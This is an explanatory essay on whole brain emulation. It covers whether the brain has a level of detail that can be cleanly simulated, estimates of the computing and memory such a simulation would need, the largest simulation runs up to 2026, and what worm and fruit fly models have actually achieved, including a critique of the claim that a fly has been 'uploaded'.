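Engineers build scale separation into digital chips. Suppose a chip treats any voltage below 0.3 volts as 0 and any voltage above 0.7 as 1. A component that turns 0 into 1 will output almost exactly 1 volt whether it receives 0.05 volts or 0.22, so small errors disappear at every step. Chirimuuta (2026) notes in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that this reliability takes energy, for instance to run the fans that stop heat from disturbing the voltages. The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru point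 to another engineered boundary in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*: the processor's instruction set, which lets the same program run on different circuits. A laptop can therefore emulate an old games console without simulating its transistors.

Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, argues that computers are easy to emulate because engineers want systems they can reason about, whereas natural selection does not favour mathematical convenience. *Is the mind a program?* adds that brains never had to run downloaded software, so they would not have benefited from separating software from hardware. The essay compares evolution to a hurried programmer who adds each feature by patching existing code, until every part depends on every other.

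Lee was answering the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011) argues that brains process signals, and that any signal processor has to keep its outputs from depending on most of what happens in its material. People, for example, can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug. If Hanson is right, an emulation would need only a decent model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Spikes fit his argument well, because a neuron renews each one at full size along its fibre, much as a chip restores its voltages.

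Neither argument identifies the level of detail a simulation would need. Hanson gives a good reason to think that many physical details don't matter, but doesn't say which ones. Lee shows that nothing guarantees a convenient level, but natural systems sometimes have one. For example, astronomers can predict the orbits of the planets, which nobody designed, without modelling their rocks.

### The roadmap's levels

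Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of eleven levels from John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants. From level 4 to level 10, each level adds detail to the one before.

| Level | What the model keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Modules and brain regions | Information processing, or connections between whole regions | Individual neurons |
| 3. Populations of neurons | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | The timing of individual spikes |
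| 4. Spiking neurons | Each neuron's spikes and the changing state of its synapses | Voltages in the neuron's separate branches |
| 5. Compartments | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each small section of a neuron | Most of the cell's chemistry |
| 6–7. Chemical concentrations | Amounts of neurotransmitters, metabolites and proteins, and the activity of genes | How proteins combine, and where they sit in the cell |
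| 8–9. Protein complexes | Those combinations and positions | The random movements of single molecules |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and behaviour of each molecule | Quantum interactions |
| 11. Quantum states | Quantum interactions within and between molecules | Nothing that matters to chemistry |

Models further down the table need steeply more computing power and far more data, though the data are simpler. Those further up need less data but a much better understanding of how the brain works. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. The participants were already interested in emulation, so the poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom treat scale separation as an assumption and say that whole brain emulation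 would be infeasible without it.

### The case that no clean level exists

*Is the mind a program?* accepts for the sake of argument that everything about the mind depends on the brain's physics. It attacks the practical claim that a simulation with limited detail, running in real time on a computer that fits on Earth, would have the same experience as the original brain. It does not attack the theoretical claim that a simulation of unlimited detail would be conscious. Much of its reasoning also applies to a simulation that only has to behave correctly. A usable model must be simple enough to run and complete enough to predict its own later states, and the essay argues that each detail added for completeness makes the model less simple.

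Its main example, taken from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP spreads waves of calcium through astrocytes, a type of support cell, and these waves alter the activity of neurons. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and makes people sleepy. Neurons also make cyclic AMP from it, which can change a neuron's response to its next inputs in less than a second and can affect how much neurotransmitter a synapse releases. The movement of ATP depends on temperature, electric fields and ion channels, so a simulation that included ATP would have to include these as well.

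These facts show that ATP affects neurons, but not that a model has to track every fluctuation in ATP. One reader suggested that leaving the fluctuations out might remove a source of error. The essayist replied that with so many candidate mechanisms, at least one probably matters. That is plausible, but even twenty extra mechanisms would make a simulation impractical only if each took a lot of computation to approximate, and the essay does not show this.

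Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues against the idea that copying a person's connectome would copy their mind. A connectome leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond. In the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can cause sleep or hallucinations within minutes, probably without changing any connections. Mandelbaum concludes that either consciousness requires biology or the mind's functional units are below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. If emulation required a molecule-for-molecule copy, it would be infeasible and possibly intractable.

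Mandelbaum's evidence shows that the connectome alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that a simulation must track single molecules. Levels 5 and 6 of the roadmap already include neuromodulation and neurotransmitter concentrations. Drug effects also suggest that concentrations are often enough, since a doctor can change a patient's mood with a measured dose without controlling where any molecule goes.

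Milinkovic and Aru's biological computationalism is a more general claim. According to their summary, Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, computation in the brain mixes continuous and discrete processes, has no clean boundary between algorithm and hardware, and owes its organisation to tight limits on energy. They do not think that only living tissue could compute this way, but they think a synthetic mind may need a new kind of machine.

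A digital program can approximate the mixture, so the missing boundary is the more serious problem. In the talk, Milinkovic describes measurements of how much finer details of brain activity improve predictions of a coarse summary's future, compared with predictions from the summary alone. The finer details helped more during wakefulness than during deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Coarse summaries therefore work worst for the waking brain, which is what a simulation would most need to reproduce. But the results concern large-scale activity, including rhythms such as alpha waves. They count against models with only a few summary variables, but don't show that a model of neurons would have to include molecules.

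Chirimuuta explains why energy limits might have prevented a clean separation between the brain's code and the physical material that carries it. A person who signals by holding one arm either up or down sends one bit. Using many angles sends more information with the same arm, but the code then depends on having something that moves like an arm. Brains evolved under severe energy limits, so Chirimuuta expects them to exploit many physical properties of their cells, including chemical reactions that use little energy. A description detailed enough to include all these properties would require too much computation to run on digital hardware.

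The arm example doesn't support that last step. If an observer can distinguish 32 angles of the arm, its position carries five bits of information, and a computer can store it in five bits. An efficient brain may have many variables that matter, but noise still limits how much information each one carries. Chirimuuta acknowledges that researchers have yet to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate both the chemical and electrical signalling in a neural circuit, and the conclusion depends on that amount.

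### What brains tolerate

Noise in a neuron's voltage hides many small effects, and the turnover of molecules also suggests that much of the brain's molecular detail is dispensable. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, reports the roboticist Hans Moravec's argument that the body replaces all its atoms by the middle of life, while the person's pattern persists. Moravec overstates the point, since most neurons last a lifetime and some of the atoms in their DNA probably do too. But most proteins in a synapse last only days or weeks, and memories can last for decades, so a memory can't depend on particular molecules. It could still depend on the number and location of each kind of molecule, because cells replace old proteins with new ones of the same type. Turnover is therefore a reason to stop above level 10, but not to leave out chemistry altogether.

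Circuits with different parts can also behave alike. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Versions with very different ion channels and synapse strengths produced almost identical rhythms. Chirimuuta cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of a cortical circuit performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

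### One neuron in seven layers

The most direct test of whether a program can simplify a neuron is *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020). They started with a level 5 model of a large neuron from rat cortex. The model includes 12 ion channels in each section of the neuron's branches, and running it requires solving thousands of equations. They fed random signals into the model's synapses, recorded its output, and trained artificial neural networks to predict from the preceding inputs whether the model would fire in each millisecond.

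A network with a single hidden unit could reproduce a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, but the detailed neuron needed seven layers of 128 units each. The published version (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the team worked, equates this to 600 to 900 conventional artificial neurons. The seven-layer network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the model it imitated. Its voltage error was typically 0.71 millivolts, well below the estimated noise in living rat cortex. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigned the higher spike probability to the correct one 99.1% of the time. Because spikes are rare, this accuracy still leaves room for false alarms.

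Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose response depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents, a network with a single layer of 128 units was enough. The receptors matter to what the neuron does, yet a network could reproduce their effects without simulating any molecules. Milinkovic and Aru mention the same receptors when they argue that a neuron's branches respond to the order in which signals arrive. Beniaguev and colleagues tested this on a model of one branch with nine synapses. A network with only four hidden units, trained on random signals, predicted the branch's peak voltage for different orders of arrival with a correlation of 0.99.

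The result shows that a program can compress level 5, but not that level 5 contains everything that matters. The network imitated another simulation, not a living cell, and only one type of neuron receiving random inputs. The simulated neuron's synapses did not learn, and the simulation included no glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), neuromodulators or gene activity. Small errors in one neuron might also add up when thousands are connected. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning would change only the network's input layer. But a neuromodulator that switches a real neuron from steady firing to bursts would change what the deeper layers have to compute. Researchers could add the neuromodulator's concentration as another input and retrain the network, but the experiment did not test whether that would work.

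### Impossible, or only expensive?

The scales of a turbulent flow are inseparable only down to a certain size. Large eddies break up into smaller ones until friction smooths out the smallest. In a typical turbulent flow of water through a pipe ten centimetres wide, the smallest eddies are about a tenth of a millimetre across, some 300,000 times the width of a water molecule, so engineers can simulate every eddy without simulating any molecules. The computation required grows quickly but only polynomially. It increases roughly as the cube of the Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent the flow is, so doubling that number multiplies the computation by about eight.

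A brain model can likewise include several levels at once. Tracking 100 chemicals throughout a 1.2-litre brain, at points ten micrometres apart (about the width of a small cell), would take 120 trillion numbers, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. Tracking ten more quantities inside every synapse would add about a thousand trillion. The total is still about a hundred billion times smaller than the number of atoms in the brain.

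In very small spaces, there can be too few particles for a concentration to describe them accurately. A dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron's branch that receives a synapse, may contain only a handful of free calcium ions at rest. A program can simulate this by counting the ions and using random numbers to decide when each one enters or leaves, without calculating the path of every water molecule around them.

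Sometimes a shortcut exists even where nobody knew of a clean level beforehand. In 2011, Lee's main example of a system that defies prediction was protein folding. Scientists understood the parts well, but Lee thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately by learning from known structures instead of simulating every atom. AlphaFold doesn't solve every case or show how a protein moves as it folds, but it undermines the argument that no computer can predict a result if the parts interact in complicated ways.

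Inseparable scales would therefore rule out a practical simulation only if they extended down to individual molecules throughout the brain, and none of the critics has shown that they do. The level required also depends on how long the simulation has to stay accurate. For one second of activity, spiking neurons or compartments with fixed synapses might be enough. Over several days, a brain forms lasting memories, which requires neurons to make new proteins. A simulation that long must include this chemistry, or at least a rule that correctly predicts its effect on each synapse. Beniaguev and colleagues found a good substitute for a neuron's electrical behaviour over milliseconds, but nobody has found a comparable one for how a neuron changes over a lifetime.

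## How much computing power would a human brain take?

Simulating every neuron in a human brain in real time would take somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10²² floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s, depending mostly on how much detail each neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer on the public rankings in late 2026 performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but brain simulations use only a small fraction of such a machine's speed.

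### Counting synaptic events

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Each spike a neuron fires travels to all its outgoing synapses, so the number of synaptic events per second is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate.

The firing rate is the least certain of these numbers. Some neurons fire ten or more times a second, but spikes use energy and most neurons are silent at any given moment, so the average over the whole brain may be one spike per second or less. With 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes per second, there are 10¹³ synaptic events per second. With 10¹⁵ synapses, there are 10¹⁵ events per second at one spike per second and 10¹⁶ at ten. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reviews more than a dozen older estimates of this kind and considers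 many of their firing rates too high.

A program has to do at least one addition per event, to change the receiving neuron's voltage. Allowing up to 100 operations per event is enough to also model the shape of the signal and some learning. At 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range that Carlsmith finds plausible for matching the brain's abilities.

### The cost of a Hodgkin-Huxley brain

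The neurons themselves also need updating, whether or not any spikes arrive. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated in 2004 that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations take about 120 operations per step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 1,200 per simulated millisecond. For a whole brain with one compartment per neuron (that is, a single voltage for the entire cell), this comes to

1,200 × 1,000 × 86 billion ≈ 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

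Dividing each neuron into 100 compartments, so that its branches can have different voltages, raises the requirement to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and 10,000 compartments, about one per synapse, would raise it to 10²¹. Izhikevich estimated that the simpler leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs only 5 operations per millisecond, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain. With neurons this simple, the synapses can easily require more computation than the neurons.

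The computing power needed to simulate the same brain also depends heavily on how the program handles synapses. If it does ten operations on each of 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second, it needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If it does those operations only when a spike reaches a synapse, and each synapse receives one spike a second on average, it needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

### Published estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for most of the levels in their roadmap. Two recent sources revise the figures for neuron-level models. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10 exaflop/s (10¹⁹ FLOP/s). In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a fairly simple model of a neuron needs 1 million to 10 million operations per second, or about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for 86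 billion neurons.

| Source | What the computer has to do | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Track the average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Schons | Run simple neuron models | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Run spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Run a human-scale simulation | 10¹⁹ |
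| Sandberg and Bostrom | Run neurons with many compartments | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Add chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Follow single molecules | 10⁴³ |

All of these estimates are rough. Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's method seems to give 10¹⁹ for spiking neurons, ten times the number they published. The agreement among older estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because most of them multiply the same few quantities and would all be wrong if that approach is wrong.

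The 2025 figure is about 10⁸ operations per second for each neuron, as in the 100-compartment calculation above, and is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for many-compartment neurons. Neither figure can be treated as the computing power a human brain requires until someone shows how many compartments a simulated neuron needs.

### Matching a task and emulating the biology

A person might take five minutes to multiply two six-digit numbers in their head. An emulation of their brain with one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment per neuron would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations to simulate those five minutes, whereas a computer can multiply the numbers directly in one operation.

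Mental arithmetic is an extreme case, since people are bad at it, but it shows why the top and bottom of the table can differ by 30 orders of magnitude without contradiction. Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's cognitive tasks by any method. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. An emulation has to do the tasks the way the brain does them, so the computing power it needs depends on which biological details it includes.

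Carlsmith relies partly on checks that don't involve counting synapses. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ calculations per second to do what the retina does, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The scaling assumes that the rest of the brain resembles the retina, so Carlsmith gives the estimate less weight.

Another check comes from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If its useful work consists of steps that erase information, a computer shouldn't need vastly more operations than that to do the same work. Carlsmith finds the argument persuasive but not conclusive. It doesn't limit the computing power needed to emulate molecules, because water molecules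 in a neuron collide constantly without erasing anything, and a program that follows them has to calculate every collision.

The lower estimates also leave out the computation needed to find the right program. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. An emulation would copy abilities that a brain has already learned, so it would avoid the training but require measurements of that brain.

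### The machines of 2026

Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s on the standard benchmark in November. In theory, that is about 20 times the speed needed to simulate a brain of one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons in real time. If each neuron had 100 compartments, the simulation would run at about a fifth of real time.

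Data centres built for AI can do far more arithmetic in total. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips installed worldwide are equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s (quoted in 翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers that AI models use, and roughly 7 × 10¹³ on 32-bit numbers. Together, the chips could therefore perform about 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or 10²¹ in 32-bit. In 32-bit arithmetic, they could run about 100 human brains at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s each, if they could be kept fully busy.

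Supercomputers run much more slowly when their processors have to keep fetching new numbers from memory. The standard benchmark for ranking them solves equations with densely filled tables of numbers, so a processor can reuse each number it fetches many times. A second benchmark, HPCG, uses tables that are mostly zeros, so the processor has to keep fetching new numbers. LineShine scores 22 petaflop/s on HPCG, 1% of its speed on the standard benchmark. El Capitan scores lower, at 17.41 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

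### Memory and communication

Brain simulation is much more like the second benchmark, because it reads a lot of data and does very little arithmetic. To deliver a neuron's spike, a program looks up each synapse the neuron makes, finds the target cell and the strength of the connection, and adds a number to the target's input.

Each of LineShine's processors can perform about 60 trillion operations per second, but its fastest memory supplies only about 4 trillion bytes per second. If a synaptic event requires reading 12 bytes and doing two operations, the memory can supply data for about 330 billion events per second. Processing them takes about 670 billion operations per second, or 1.1% of the processor's capacity. Making the processor's arithmetic ten times faster without changing the memory would therefore not speed up the simulation.

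Storing the synapses also takes a lot of memory. Identifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. The strength of the connection takes another five and the spike's travel time eight, for a total of 50 bits, or a little over six bytes, per synapse. That comes to 0.6 petabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses and 6 petabytes for 10¹⁵ (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain, and name memory and the links between processors as the main bottlenecks.

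No single processor has that much memory, so the simulated brain has to be spread over thousands of them, which must exchange spikes over a network. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic in a human-scale simulation on LineShine. Each process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages averaging 357 bytes. Network links of this kind reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes, so sending such small ones separately would waste more than nine-tenths of their capacity. The software therefore bundles messages heading the same way. It also makes use of the time real spikes take to travel along nerve fibres. In this model the delay averages 76 time steps, so a spike can cross the network while the processors calculate the steps in between.

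This works only up to a point. When Feng and colleagues spread half a brain over all 18,432 of their computers, parallel efficiency fell to 71%, because each computer finished its calculations before the messages arrived. Speeding up the simulation of a given brain is therefore harder than simulating a bigger brain at the same speed.

The record runs save memory by a method that wouldn't work for emulating a particular person. A program that chooses a neuron's connections at random doesn't have to store them. It can store the short number that started the random sequence and regenerate the connections each time the neuron fires. In tests on a small part of their model, Feng and colleagues used this method and a more compact index to reduce memory use to 21.8% of the original. Izhikevich did something similar in 2005 because, according to Carlsmith, storing the synapses would have taken 10,000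 terabytes. A real brain's connections don't come from a random-number generator, and learning keeps changing them, so an emulation would have to store them all.

### The largest runs

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 27 processors (2005) | 100 billion | almost 10¹⁵ | 50 days | Generated at random |
| K computer, Japan (2013) | 1.8 billion | 10 trillion | 40 minutes | Generated at random |
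| Fudan University, 14,012 GPUs (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 2 minutes | Generated from brain scans |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, Japan (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 seconds | Generated from mouse brain atlases |
| Monkey visual cortex, 32 GPUs (2025) | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 15 seconds | Generated from anatomical data |
| CerebroSim on LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported | Generated from brain scans |

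None of these runs used a measured map of individual synapses. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks, used scans to estimate how strongly each pair of blocks is connected, and drew the connections between individual neurons at random. A block of cortex in their model contains almost 900,000 neurons, and the scans do not constrain which of those neurons connect to which. The model's synapses also never change. The speed of such simulations does not show how closely they behave like brains.

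CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1.1% of the theoretical peak of the computers it used. The main part of a run took about 49 minutes, but Feng and colleagues don't report how much brain activity that covered, so nobody can work out the slowdown from the paper. For the Fudan run, Schons gives a slowdown of 120. Running that model in real time would have taken about 1.7 million of the same GPUs, even if speed increased in proportion to their number. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons needs about 20,000 GPUs. Newer chips account for part of the gap, but the estimate clearly assumes much better efficiency than anyone has achieved at this scale.

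The mouse simulation is smaller but much more detailed. It covers 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, which ran it with the Allen Institute in Seattle. Each neuron is a tree of compartments with its own ion currents. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that the simulation ran 32 times slower than real time, and Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflop/s. If both figures describe the same run, each neuron took about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per simulated second, about 200 times the figure used in the 100-compartment calculation.

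At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The real figure would probably be lower, since most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few branches. The 16 billion neurons in the cortex alone would need about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. So for neurons modelled in this much detail, the 2025 revision's 10¹⁹ looks too low, and Sandberg and Bostrom's 10²² is closer.

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, predict that the German supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Futurism's *Computer Brain* wrongly reports that researchers demonstrated a network of that many neurons, matching the human cerebral cortex, on JUPITER. The largest network the team ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, randomly connected, on 1,024 GPUs of an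 Italian machine. To predict memory use beyond that size, they had four GPUs build their share of a larger network without building the rest or simulating any activity. The prediction is reasonable, but it gives little indication of how fast the full network would run.

### A large constant and an exponential

Feng and colleagues also tested how the computing needed grows with the size of the network. They enlarged the simulated network in step with the number of computers, from 144 to 18,432, so that each computer had about the same amount of work. The calculation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds at every size. Waiting for messages between computers added some time, but the largest run still had 91% of the efficiency of the smallest, so a network 128 times larger needed only slightly more than 128 times the computing. The estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues follow the same pattern.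 A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and they estimate that simulating it would take 1,000 to 2,000 times the FLOP/s.

A neuron-level simulation of a human brain is therefore tractable. The difficulty is a large constant factor, the computation needed per neuron multiplied by 86 billion. Better chips, faster memory and more money all make this easier, and the simulation need not run in real time. The Allen Institute suggested in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre, which is expensive but on a scale that companies already build.

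An exact simulation of the brain's quantum state would be a different kind of problem, because each added qubit doubles the memory needed to store the state in full. According to NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, JUPITER holds the record for simulating a general-purpose quantum computer, at 50 qubits. Stored in full at standard precision, the state of 50 qubits takes up about 18 petabytes, enough memory to simulate at least six human brains at the neuron level.

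Even if each of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ atoms had only two possible states, a complete description would take 2 to the power of 10²⁶ numbers, a count that is itself about 3 × 10²⁵ digits long. No known method lets an ordinary computer avoid this exponential growth for interacting quantum particles in general. A brain simulation can avoid it if superpositions in neurons are too short-lived to matter, as the evidence suggests.

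## What have brain simulations achieved so far?

Nobody has yet produced a convincing emulation of any animal's whole brain, not even a worm's. Existing models reproduce particular behaviours or patterns of activity. How much each one proves depends on what its builders measured in real animals, what they had to assume, and what they counted as success.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system, which they had spent 15 years piecing together from images of several worms. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells). Biologists have since mapped about ten more worms, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

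A laptop could easily run a model of 300 neurons, but researchers lack some of the data needed to build an accurate one. The connectome shows which neurons connect, but a simulation also requires the strength of each connection, whether it excites or inhibits, and how each neuron turns its input into output. Most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, and researchers have measured only a few of the ion channels that produce these voltages.

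In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues directly tested how well the wiring predicts activity. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from what the connectome suggests, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combines the connectome with a simulated body. The volunteers borrow missing ion-channel values from other species and judge the model by comparing its movements with those of real worms. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find food by smell. Signals travel from its nervous system to its body but not back. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, includes feedback from the body and surroundings, and reproduces the worm's zigzag path.

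In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings of brain activity from 284 worms. The networks can predict this activity for up to about 20 seconds. They are simulations rather than emulations because they learn only the patterns in the recordings.

Even the recordings are incomplete. One of the best datasets covers about 150 of the worm's 300 neurons, in 16-minute sessions at fewer than two images a second. A model of the worm is therefore still unavailable, 40 years after White's map.

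### Turning the fly's connectome into a program

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had already turned an earlier release, with 127,400 neurons, into a working model. Each neuron follows a version of the leaky integrate-and-fire equation:

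τ d*V*/d*t* = *E* − *V* + *g*

The resting voltage *E* is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45, and the time constant τ is 20 milliseconds. The last term, *g*, is the input from other neurons. When a neuron spikes, the program adds 0.275 millivolts to the *g* of each target cell for every synapse between them, or subtracts it if the spiking neuron is inhibitory. This input then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. A spike that arrives through 100 synapses adds 27.5 millivolts to *g*, but the input fades so fast that the target's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The voltage must rise 7 millivolts from rest for the target to fire, so it takes two such spikes arriving together.

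Shiu and colleagues took the number of synapses from the connectome. To decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, they used another program's predictions of which chemical it releases. They adjusted the 0.275 millivolts themselves and took the other values from earlier experiments and models. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and assumed that neurons are silent until something stimulates them.

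They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. In a real fly, sugar makes the proboscis (the feeding tube) extend, partly through a motor neuron called MN9. MN9 fired in every run of the model. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one of 100 shuffled versions, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

### Testing the model on living flies

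In the largest test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted the result correctly for 101 types, or 95%. Only 14 types caused extension, so a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87%. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, because 10 of the 11 types it predicted would cause extension did so.

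The model also predicted effects that would be hard to guess from a list of connections. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The second group also seems to excite inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

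The model also predicted that certain taste neurons, which earlier research had linked to an attraction to low concentrations of salt, would suppress feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. When the researchers activated these neurons in flies with light, the flies responded less to a weak sugar solution but still responded to a strong one, as predicted.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct, or 84% without the test of 106 neuron types. Most were about which neurons become active or affect a behaviour, and Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's exact firing rates are probably wrong. The model's assumptions explain some of its failures. In the real fly, activating a neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the model that other neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing. The model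 also leaves out gap junctions, hunger, and the slower chemical signals that made it hard to predict the worm's neural activity from its wiring.

Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, however accurate it is. The model must include nearly all the neurons, use an accurate connectome, represent different cell types, and work at the timescale of spikes. The neurons can be as simple as those in the fly model. That model comes close to meeting the standard, but fails on cell types because it treats all neurons as electrically identical.

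### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). He doesn't explain the figure there, but it matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper, which tested a brain model without a body. Another announcement, quoted by Human Progress, gives the brain model's accuracy as 95%, the score in the 106-type test. Neither number measures how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

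Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the system in detail. It connects Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints that other researchers had built. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads.
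3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these.
4. Controllers in the body turn those signals into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The walking controllers had already learned to imitate real flies, so the brain model only controls when the body walks and where it turns. The demonstration included none of the roughly 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, that turn the brain's commands into leg movements in a living fly.

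*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published two weeks after the video, points out that a short script could replace the connectome. If the script made the fly groom when there is dust, eat when there is sugar and otherwise walk forward, the result would look much the same on screen. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the flickering neurons shown beside the fly come from a separate model of the visual system. Eon itself calls that model's activity "somewhat decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does.

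Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to connect a simulation of the *worm's* connectome to a fly's body. The resulting "digital sphinx" walked like a fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says a random network might do as well in Eon's system, and that Eon has published too little for anyone to tell. The article says Eon also used reinforcement learning, but the company's account describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand, so the sphinx may not be an exact parallel.

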